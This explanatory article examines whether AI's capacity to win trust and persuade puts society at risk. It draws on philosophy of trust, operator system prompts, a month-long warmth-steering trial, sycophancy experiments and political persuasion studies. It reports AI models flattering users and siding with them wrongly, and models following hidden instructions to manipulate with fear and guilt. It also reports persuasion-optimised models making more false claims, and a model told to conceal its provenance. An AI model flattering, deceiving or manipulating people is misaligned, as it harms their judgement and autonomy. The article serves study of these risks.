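# Does AI's ability to win trust and persuade people put society at risk?

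## What do trust, persuasion and manipulation mean when one side is an AI?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. Most research on it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a chatbot can hold a conversation and fit each reply to what the person has just written. Shops, charities, employers, political campaigns and criminals could all use this ability. The terms used to discuss AI persuasion come largely from philosophers and psychologists, who debated trust and manipulation long before chatbots existed.

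An invented case shows why these words need careful definitions. A man who is behind on his rent opens a budgeting chatbot. The chatbot asks about his week, follows up on a car repair he mentioned earlier, correctly explains how his credit card interest builds up, and recommends an app that shows all his accounts on one screen. It then helps him install the app and link his bank account. The operator, meaning the business or person who deployed the model and gave it its instructions, is an honest firm. The app works, and three months later he has paid off his overdue rent.

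The same conversation could happen with a thief as the operator. The app copies the man's bank login, and the thief empties his account by morning. Everything on the man's screen was the same, and the explanation of credit card interest was just as correct.

### Trust and reliance

Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), said that moral philosophers had hardly discussed trust, and first defined it as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". A person who trusts leaves someone else an opportunity to do harm and is confident that they will not take it. In Baier's account, A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B gets some discretion in looking after it. In the budgeting case, C is a bank balance.

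"Accepted" can mislead here, since the man never deliberately accepted anything. Baier (1997) explained in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* that trust need not start with a voluntary act, and that the truster need not think of betrayal at all.

Relying on someone is weaker than trusting them. In Baier's example, Kant's neighbours set their day by his regular habits. If he had slept in, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had counted on his routine and not on his good will towards them. So, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who monitor and constrain someone else's behaviour may rely on that person, but they do not trust them.

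This account fits a chatbot badly. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, mostly researchers at Google DeepMind, hold in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) that AI systems cannot have mental states, emotions or bonds with people. If so, the chatbot has no good will for the man to depend on, and strictly speaking he only relies on it, much as the neighbours relied on Kant. The same paper uses a less demanding definition from research on information systems, in which trust is a "willingness to depend" on another party despite possible bad consequences. Widened to cover things as well as people, this definition makes trust the willingness to depend on someone or something even though you could be harmed if it lets you down. It describes what the man does, whether or not the chatbot has a mind.

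Good will still matters, but it has to come from the people behind the software. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) distinguishes trust in an assistant from trust in its developers, and "competence trust" (that it can do the job) from "alignment trust" (that the motives behind it are right). These distinctions apply to operators too. The man's confidence in the chatbot's grasp of interest rates is competence trust, and it is justified in both versions of the story. His alignment trust is misplaced in the second, where the person who betrays him, in Baier's full sense, is a thief he may never have thought about.

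### Why more trust is the wrong aim

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that we should trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the rest. This means judging particular people in particular matters. For example, she would trust a certain teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. Her tests are competence, honesty and reliability. She called the general aim of increasing trust stupid. The people who handed their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had plenty of trust. Companies and governments often adopt a version of this aim when they talk as if the public ought to trust AI more. Trustworthiness depends on whether the trusted party is competent, honest and acting in your interest, whereas trust is something the other side gives, wisely or not.

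O'Neill, in *Trust, Trustworthiness and Audit*, explains why it is so hard to judge who is trustworthy. People who dupe others for a living profit from misplaced trust, and the untrustworthy have to hide their dishonesty because a fraud that is easy to detect fails. Other people's trust is also poor evidence. O'Neill answers the advertiser's claim that 50,000 consumers of a biscuit cannot be wrong by saying that they "jolly well can". She recommends indirect evidence of honesty, reliability, competence and motivation, such as the specification, brand name and guarantee that a shopper who knows little about computers relies on.

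None of this removes the risk. O'Neill said in her 2002 Reith Lectures, in a passage republished by the University of Cambridge, "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust". We need trust only where we lack proof, so some of it will always be misplaced. Refusing to trust also causes harm. Her example is the parents who wrongly mistrusted the MMR vaccine and so exposed their own and other people's children to measles. A man who had learned to distrust every chatbot would have kept his money in the second version of the story, but he would also have stayed in arrears in the first.

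### Persuasion, manipulation, compliance, deference

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds, rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, which creates a false belief, is one kind of manipulation, but people can also manipulate without lying. Someone who plays on a person's guilt to get a donation, for example, may not give them any false beliefs. Coercion, which uses threats and similar means, doesn't count as persuasion because people can in theory resist persuasion.

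Persuasion and manipulation differ in method, but even a good method can lead to harm. Someone persuaded by sound nutritional advice may feed a child a meal without knowing that the child is allergic to it. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore distinguish outcome harm, which follows from what the person ends up believing or doing, from process harm, which is the damage manipulation does to a person's ability to decide for themselves, even if nothing else goes wrong. They also admit that the two methods are hard to tell apart in practice. A fitness coach, for example, may cite solid evidence on exercise and shame the client's body in the same session.

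Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be covert, and intent is hard to apply when the speaker is a machine. The 2024 definition mostly avoids the problem by focusing on the likely effect of an AI's output on the person reading it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, includes intent again. It defines manipulation as influencing a decision by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" the target's capacity to reason. When a chatbot manipulates someone, the intent may have come from its operator.

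On either definition, the thief's conversation is manipulative because it presents an app that steals as a budgeting tool. The honest firm's conversation is rational persuasion with some warmth added. Yet the two transcripts are identical, so whether a message is deceptive depends partly on facts outside the text. This is a problem for anyone who tries to measure manipulation by reading transcripts.

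Persuasion can lead to compliance and deference. Compliance is doing what another party asks, such as installing an app or signing a petition, and people sometimes comply without changing their minds about anything. Deference is adopting an adviser's view in place of one's own judgement. If the man had doubts about linking his bank account and dropped them because the chatbot called the step routine, he deferred. Most patients defer to their doctors and are right to, but whether deference is wise depends on how good the adviser is.

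### How an operator steers a model

A chatbot's behaviour has several sources, and the user sees almost none of them. The first is post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned language, which shapes how it behaves in conversation. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publishes a document for this purpose. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) states that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes the model's behaviour. It treats operators and users as separate parties, both of whom the model is meant to help. It also concedes that the model may not always behave as intended. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes the same about its own models and gives reasons, including that training cannot cover every situation and that a model can produce the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in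 a new situation.

An operator usually rents a model that has already been trained and steers it with a system prompt, written instructions that apply throughout the conversation. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) explains that the system prompt takes precedence over what the user types. If the system prompt forbids copyrighted material and the user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi, the model should refuse.

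OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks the instructions they follow. Fixed "root" rules come first, then OpenAI's own instructions, then the operator's (which OpenAI calls "developer" messages), then the user's, and finally softer guidelines. The document acknowledges that users may not know the higher-ranked messages exist, and that their goals may not match the developer's. In one example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the approved reply is a plain no, followed by an argument. The commentary notes that the user may not know the developer has switched off the default of objectivity. An explicit instruction can also override the default of honesty. In another example, a model told to hide which company's technology it runs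 on tells the user it isn't sure.

All operators must still follow root rules, and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit some forms of intentional deception. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but this promise does not cover a shop's chatbot built on the same model.

Most providers keep their system prompts confidential, and many instruct their models not to reveal them. Neumann and colleagues accept that secrecy has legitimate uses, such as protecting proprietary methods and making safety rules harder to get around. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) notes that some companies publish their prompts voluntarily and that some jurisdictions have begun to require or encourage disclosure in specific contexts. But prompts also change fast, so someone who has formed a careful view of a chatbot may soon be using one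 with different instructions. On 9 July 2025 xAI deleted a line encouraging its chatbot Grok to make politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. On 12 July it added a similar line, and on 15 July it added an instruction not to base answers on the stated beliefs of xAI or its owner, Elon Musk.

Publishing the system prompt would help with slanted opinions but do little about the thief. The thief's prompt could be identical to the honest firm's, with instructions to be friendly, help people budget and recommend this app, because the dishonesty is in the app. Even a model trained to refuse to help with theft would have no reason to refuse, since, as OpenAI points out, a model can go only on what it can observe in the current interaction.

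### Cues and the thing itself

People have to judge an AI by what they can see, which in a chat is its fluency, attention and apparent knowledge. El-Sayed and colleagues list features of a model that build trust and rapport, including politeness, praise, mirroring the user's manner and agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right. Agreement seems to have a strong effect. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) reports that whether an AI shared a person's opinions mattered substantially more than whether it matched their personality.

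Between people, attention and warmth are some evidence of good intentions. A stranger who spends three evenings going through your debts is probably not a thief, because most thieves would not spend that much time. A chatbot's attention costs its operator almost nothing, and one sentence in a system prompt can make it warmer. A correct explanation of interest rates is still fair evidence of competence, but it is no evidence of what the operator wants. The user's safety depends on the operator's instructions and incentives, and the danger in persuasive AI comes largely from the user's inability to inspect them.

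This gap is old. Shop assistants work on commissions that customers never see, and Baier remarked that trust is always an invitation to confidence tricksters. El-Sayed and colleagues think three things are new: a model can adjust its approach to each reply, a long exchange can move someone in steps too small to notice, and no human reviews the vast majority of these conversations. Human fraudsters already worked this way in romance-baiting scams, befriending victims over weeks before steering them into a fake investment. Users may also blame or credit the wrong party. Neumann and colleagues warn that people can mistake behaviour that came from a system prompt for a trait of the model itself.

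Better evidence would have to be about the AI's operator and be hard to fake. O'Neill trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it takes them back without asking questions, which makes the shop vulnerable to her. A firm that covers its customers' losses makes itself vulnerable in a similar way. A thief can promise to cover losses too, but will disappear before paying.

### Reading the experiments

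Much of the evidence on how far AI can influence people comes from randomised experiments. Chance decides which participants get which treatment, so the groups start out alike on average, and a later difference between them comes from the treatment or from luck. The control group gets no treatment, or an ordinary alternative. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, gave about a third of their 10,101 participants a set of slanted information cards. The rest talked to a model whose system prompt contained a covert goal, such as winning the person over to a policy. For half of these participants, the prompt also included an instruction to use manipulative tactics. The study therefore compares a conversation with slanted reading matter, which is a harder test than comparing it with nothing. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal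 to fear or guilt, with that instruction and 8.8% without it, a difference of 21.5 percentage points (pp). The rate more than tripled, but a rise from 1% to 3.4% is also more than a tripling, and that is only 2.4 pp. The researchers measured belief by recording opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, and compliance by recording whether people agreed to sign a petition or give up part of a bonus. In the American policy study the whole bonus was $3, because ethics rules do not let researchers put participants' savings at risk.

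## How do people come to trust an AI system?

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described ELIZA, a simple program that played a therapist by turning people's statements back into questions. According to SmarterArticles' *Real Grief for Simulated Friends* (2026), colleagues who knew exactly how it worked began confiding in it, and his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

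ELIZA offered little besides attention. Today's chatbots also give good answers, seem impartial, are available at any hour, sometimes remember earlier conversations, sound friendly and tend to agree with the user. Any of these traits could lead people to trust them, though the best experiments are mainly about memory, warmth and agreement.

### Who confides in chatbots

Estimates of how many people turn to AI for emotional support depend heavily on what the survey asks. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that one in ten US adults, and one in five of those under 30, get emotional support from chatbots. The figure in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) is 27%, because Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center counted any social, emotional or personal use. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues found in *Neural steering vectors reveal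 dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) that a third of 2,028 British adults had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, though only 4% did so daily. The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed about 1,058 people in 70 countries and found that 43% turned to AI with emotional or personal problems at least once a week.

Few of these people seem to have set out to find an AI companion. In the British sample, 68% of those who used AI this way used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used a companionship app. The keenest users are not obviously isolated either. *Use of AI for emotional support* (2026), which compared several countries, found the most positive views among people who were married, religious, aged 25 to 44 and better off. It also collected 731 real prompts, most of them about loneliness, stress,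 relationship conflicts or mental health.

Many users say AI helps them. In the Elon survey, 59% of those who used AI socially agreed that it gave them the support they needed, a third considered it a friend, and 39% said it understood them better than most people do. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) quotes a TikTok user who credits ChatGPT with easing their anxiety about dating, health and work. In the school's own survey of 750 people in the UK, about one in five had at least once taken a chatbot's relationship advice over that of a therapist or trusted friend. These answers show that people value the conversations, but they are weaker evidence that the conversations do them good, because people who were disappointed by a chatbot have often stopped using it and so are missing from surveys of users.

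### Competence and availability

Most people first use a chatbot as a tool. Pew found that searching for information was the most common use, at 42% of US adults, and that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work. Someone who has had good answers about spreadsheets for a year has real evidence that the chatbot is competent with spreadsheets. They may then ask it about their marriage. Kirk and colleagues found that heavy AI users were 11 times more likely than others to have sought company or support from AI. This may be because trust spreads from one subject to the next, or because people who like AI use it for everything. If trust does spread this way, it fails O'Neill's test of judging particular people in particular matters.

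A simpler reason people turn to AI is that it is always available. Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026) reports on a survey of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland. About nine in ten had used AI tools, and many gave constant availability and the lack of judgement as reasons. More than three in five users called AI a "life adviser" or a "confidant". Even so, chatbots had not displaced the people around them. Friends and parents topped the list of people with whom respondents found it easy to discuss personal issues, at 68% and 61%.

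Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users grieve when an update changes the personality of their AI companion. They had come to depend on something that the operator could alter without asking them. A friend might be asleep at three in the morning, when a chatbot is available, but a friend's personality doesn't usually change overnight because of a company's decision.

### Warmth and memory: a month-long trial

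Kirk and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, ran an experiment on how an AI's friendliness affects people over time. They used Llama 3.1 70B, a model Meta had released openly. Using thousands of pairs of friendly and impersonal replies, they found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user. Adding this "steering vector" while the model wrote made its replies warmer, and subtracting it made them colder.

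The researchers gave the model five personality settings. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the relationship. The coldest was formal and behaved like a tool. A system prompt could have produced similar personalities, but participants could then have talked the model out of them. When simulated users asked for a change of style, the behaviour of prompted models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model's shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

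Of the 2,028 adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation. Each talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks in the spring and early summer of 2025. Researchers randomly assigned which version they got, whether they discussed their own lives or UK policy, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

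The table gives the average difference that Kirk and colleagues found between the friend-like and tool-like models, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Lead of friend-like models, in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 |
| How likeable it was | 5.4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (consistent with chance) |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
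| Reliance on the model | 2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 |

Friendliness made the model more appealing without making it seem more useful. The measure of reliance combined whether people acted on the model's advice or used its information with whether they wished to discuss problems with it between sessions. This measure is the closest to trust in the sense of willingness to depend, and friendliness raised it only a little. The subject of the conversation affected reliance more than friendliness did. People who talked about their own lives scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who talked about policy, although they rated the model 4.3 points less helpful. Part of the gap in reliance is unsurprising, since a debate about policy gives people little advice to act on.

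Comfort in sharing personal thoughts is another kind of trust, because confiding in someone gives them the means to do harm. It averaged 68 out of 100 across all the groups, well above the other measures of attachment, so even the coldest models did not make most people uncomfortable about sharing.

Giving the model memory had surprisingly little effect. Participants whose model remembered their earlier conversations found it no more engaging, likeable or helpful than other participants did, and their wellbeing was no different. They saw it as slightly more of a friend, by 3 points. However, the model had at most four weeks of short conversations to remember, and a companion with years of conversations to draw on might have a stronger effect.

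People preferred moderately friendly models to very friendly ones, and they also became most attached to the moderate ones. The researchers scored 100 commercial models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was about as friendly as Llama with a little over a quarter of the full friendliness adjustment.

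The appeal of friendliness also faded. After the first conversation, people rated the friend-like models 11 points more engaging than the tool-like ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to about 4 points, because ratings of the friend-like models fell slightly while ratings of the tool-like ones rose. Over the same month, participants in every group became sadder about the end of each week's conversations, by about 2 points a week on average, and the increase was steeper with friendlier models. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

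At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and finishing at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took unpaid time. After a month of conversations, 44% chose to say goodbye, compared with 28% of people who had talked to the model only once. But people were not randomly assigned to the month-long or the shorter study, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Those who said goodbye had reported more sadness than those who did not, 66 points against 36. Moderately friendly models got the most goodbyes, but the coldest model got many too, perhaps because people were curious how it would respond. Nearly 16% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest model felt worse afterwards.

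### Wanting more while enjoying less

AISI's researchers see an early sign of dependence in these results. They draw on a distinction in psychology between liking an experience and wanting to repeat it. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler may keep returning to a machine that is no longer much fun. In the trial, ratings of the friendly models fell and participants in every group felt less understood as the weeks passed, yet their sadness about endings grew. People who had talked to friendly models were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on AISI's work, Gausen (2025) described these patterns as addiction-like.

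The measurements don't fully support this reading. The main evidence of wanting was agreement with a single statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", which people might also agree with about a good evening class. Participants were also earning £12 an hour, and some may have been sorry to see the work end. Pay can't explain the difference between friendly and tool-like models, since everyone got the same wage, but it could explain part of the rise in every group. The extra rise with friendlier models was small and only just statistically significant. People enjoyed the friendly models less than they had at the start, but at the end of the month they still found them more engaging than the cold ones.

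Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals and found that about 23% of participants showed the worrying combination of falling liking and rising sadness, while both rose for 45%. This sorting ignored the size of the changes, so someone whose ratings slipped by a point counted as much as someone who had lost all enjoyment. A separate check that did use size found a wider gap between wanting and liking under the conditions most like real companionship. Compared with tool-like models, friendly ones added about one person to the worrying group for every 20 who used them.

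*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues of 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers concluded that the studies did not establish either true attachment or addiction by clinical definitions. In attachment theory, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when they are apart. Problematic use means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out the rest of life, or carrying on despite harm.

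The AISI trial could not have shown loss of control, because the researchers fixed the length and number of the sessions. That limit could hide a problem as easily as exaggerate one. People can talk to an ordinary app all night, and *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026), a study of 16 users, found that some companion apps discourage users from leaving when they say goodbye.

The trial provides fairly good evidence that friendliness made people miss the model more without leaving them better off. Friendly models lifted people's mood slightly more than cold ones did during each conversation, but the advantage shrank over the month, and neither emotional nor social health differed measurably at the end. People who discussed their own lives ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. A comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that the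 personal discussions did no harm and the policy discussions did some good, though again people were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

Participants who started with poorer social lives found the AI less engaging than others did, but were more inclined to seek AI companionship afterwards. If this pattern holds outside the experiment, some of the people most drawn to AI companions will enjoy them less than other users do.

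### Agreement and apparent impartiality

The friendlier models were probably also more sycophantic, meaning they agreed with or flattered users too readily, and this may explain some of people's preference for them. When Kirk and colleagues tested their steered model for sycophancy, its score rose from 37% at the coldest setting they tried to 89% at the warmest, though the trial itself used less extreme settings.

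Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often AI agrees with users. Across 11 models, AI endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only cases where the community had said yes. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time. In one example, described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. The tests ran from March to August 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

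The researchers then asked 800 Americans to recall a conflict from their own lives and discuss it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. They gave the model hidden instructions to treat the person's behaviour as justified in half of the conversations and as unjustified in the other half. Participants whose behaviour was treated as justified were about one point surer on a seven-point scale that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

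They also trusted the model more. They rated its ability 8% higher than the other group did and its integrity 9% higher, each a difference of a little under half a point on a scale from 0 to 7. They were also 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. Both groups talked to the same model with the same knowledge, so agreement alone made it seem more competent as well as better motivated.

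The experiment had no neutral group, however. The model told everyone it didn't flatter that they had behaved badly, and criticism may lower trust as much as flattery raises it. Cheng and colleagues had considered neutral replies, but found that people often took them as approval. The experiment therefore shows that people trust an AI more when it takes their side than when it takes the other side, but it doesn't measure how much trust flattery would add to an even-handed conversation.

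A second experiment, with 804 people, varied tone and agreement independently. Participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply, which was either warm or machine-like and either took their side or didn't. Agreement again raised trust. A warm tone made no significant difference on its own, although it slightly weakened the effect of agreement on belief in the model's integrity. This fits with the AISI trial if agreement affects how people judge advice, while warmth affects how much they miss the adviser. Warmth may also need time to have an effect, so a single reply to an imagined problem is a poor test of it.

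Flattery works better when its source seems neutral. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had talked to the critical version. In a third experiment, with 801 people, those who saw their adviser as more objective were also more affected by its flattery. This makes sense, because people can attribute a friend's praise partly to loyalty but are more likely to take a neutral judge's praise as a fair assessment.

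Many people credit chatbots with this kind of fairness. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, half the respondents trusted their chatbot to act in their best interest, and 38% trusted AI to make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives. They trusted the companies that build AI much less. But a chatbot's good conduct depends on the companies that train the model and the operators that write its instructions, so even years of good advice may not justify trusting the chatbot while distrusting the organisations behind it.

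### People who distrust AI

Many people do not trust AI, and opinion about its emotional uses is mostly unfavourable. In a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 US adults, reported in Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026), 39% thought chatbots did more to hurt than help people who used them for support with loneliness, while 19% thought they did more to help. For depression, the figures were 36% and 17%.

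Young adults use chatbots for emotional support more than older adults do, but they are also pessimistic about it. In Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026), 49% of adults under 30 said that chatbots did more to hurt lonely people than to help them, and 23% said the opposite. The users and the pessimists may largely be different people, but some young adults may use chatbots for support while thinking them bad for people in general.

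Distrusting the source of advice may not protect people much from its influence. In their third experiment, Cheng and colleagues showed people identical replies and told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. People who believed the advice came from an AI rated the adviser's integrity about a point lower on the eight-step scale and its ability about half a point lower. Yet flattery shifted their view of the dispute as much as it did for people who believed the adviser was human. In the experiment on tone, AI flattery raised confidence slightly more among people who thought well of AI in general than among those who didn't.

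## How well can AI change what people think and do?

Sycophantic chatbots tend to persuade people that they were in the right, which is easy to do. Politics is a better test of persuasive power, because the AI often has to argue for a position that the person dislikes. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2025 and reported the largest set of experiments on this question up to then.

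Nearly 77,000 UK adults took part. Each rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with a statement about one of 707 political issues, talked to one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and then rated the statement again. The researchers told the model which side to argue for. They compared the final ratings with those of a control group whom no AI had tried to persuade.

Averaged across versions of the experiment, the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. The larger shift would take someone from 40, on the "disagree" side of the scale, to 55, on the "agree" side. Much of this effect does not require a conversation. A 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a live conversation with the same model added another 3.6 points. A month later, people who had talked to GPT-4o retained 36% to 42% of the original change.

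### What makes a model persuasive

Bigger models were only slightly more persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in the first stage of training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Developers' later changes to a model could matter more. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, though the two were thought to be the same size.

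Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. They used more than 56,000 conversations to teach a second model to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the second model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of Meta's open Llama models by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3. It also made a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much. Training models to imitate successful conversations made no clear difference.

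The instructions in the prompt also mattered. A model moved people by 8.3 points when told simply to be as persuasive as it could, and by 10.6 points when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Some subtler techniques did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive, including moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (asking about people's experiences and listening without judging).

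Personal data made the models only slightly more persuasive. Many people have worried about "microtargeting" since the consultancy Cambridge Analytica claimed to have used it in 2016. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party as well. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. But even models without this data could respond to what the person typed. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding personal data, not the total effect of adapting to the person.

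The best predictor of persuasion was information density, measured as the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between versions of the experiment, and for 75% among models that had gone through a developer's own training.

The claims were mostly accurate, with 81% passing a fact-check that the researchers had validated against professional fact-checkers. But changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. When told to focus on information, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would shift people's views by 15.9 points,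 or by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average version.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the study, says in Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026) that a model pushed to keep producing facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them.

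### Voters and candidates

Chatbots also changed opinions about candidates, by much more in some countries than in others. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for one side before national elections. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). About two months before the 2024 US election, conversations about policy moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Donald Trump. Rand, who also worked on this study, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", though it was larger than the effect of campaign advertisements. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

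Voters' prior knowledge may explain part of the gap. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about, and American voters probably had little left to learn about Trump.

Vargiu and Nai report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) that roughly a third of the effect lasted a month. People also changed how they said they would vote. In the United States, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after people talked with the pro-Harris chatbot.

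These experiments also tested directly how much facts matter, by forbidding some of the chatbots to use any. That made them much less persuasive overall, although the results for stated votes were mixed. In Canada, the share of participants who said they would vote for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, rose by 7.2 percentage points after a normal conversation in his favour and by only 2.5 points after one without facts. For his Liberal rival, Mark Carney, the ban made no clear difference. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims.

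### AI against skilled persuaders

For some time, AI was about as persuasive as people. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a 2023 review of 121 experiments that found no difference between AI and humans in changing attitudes or behaviour. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) describes a 2025 review of seven newer studies that also found them equally persuasive on average, though the results varied widely.

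In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with much stronger human persuaders. UK adults discussed one of ten policy issues in a chat window, not knowing whether they were talking to a person or a model. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions, and how much further the AI moved them.

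| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

No human persuader did better than the average AI conversation. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically already had about 10,000 conversations.

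Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching. Over two four-hour sessions they could practise against the AI, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, a rise of 54%. They became slightly more persuasive, but by an amount consistent with chance. The AI still led by 4.1 points, down from 6.0 in the debaters' own first round. (The 4.6 in the table is lower because it pools AI conversations from several rounds.)

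The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers held some of the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Normally the AI wrote 294 words per reply and sent them in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The difference between the restricted models and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

At equal length and speed, the AI argued about as well as a coached champion, so its lead came from how much it could write. The researchers think the extra writing helped because it contained more claims. Slowing the AI cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants also rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Those ratings fell nearly twice as far as their ratings of how well they felt understood. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the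 number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness.

The coaching figures, however, imply that the debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation even after their training. They were then as persuasive as an AI that made about 12, so either each claim was more persuasive or the debaters were persuasive for some other reason. The restriction also changed several things at once, since people had to wait a minute and a half for each short reply. The experiment shows that the AI's lead came from the speed and length of its replies. These plausibly helped by letting it make more claims, but the evidence for that is mostly correlational.

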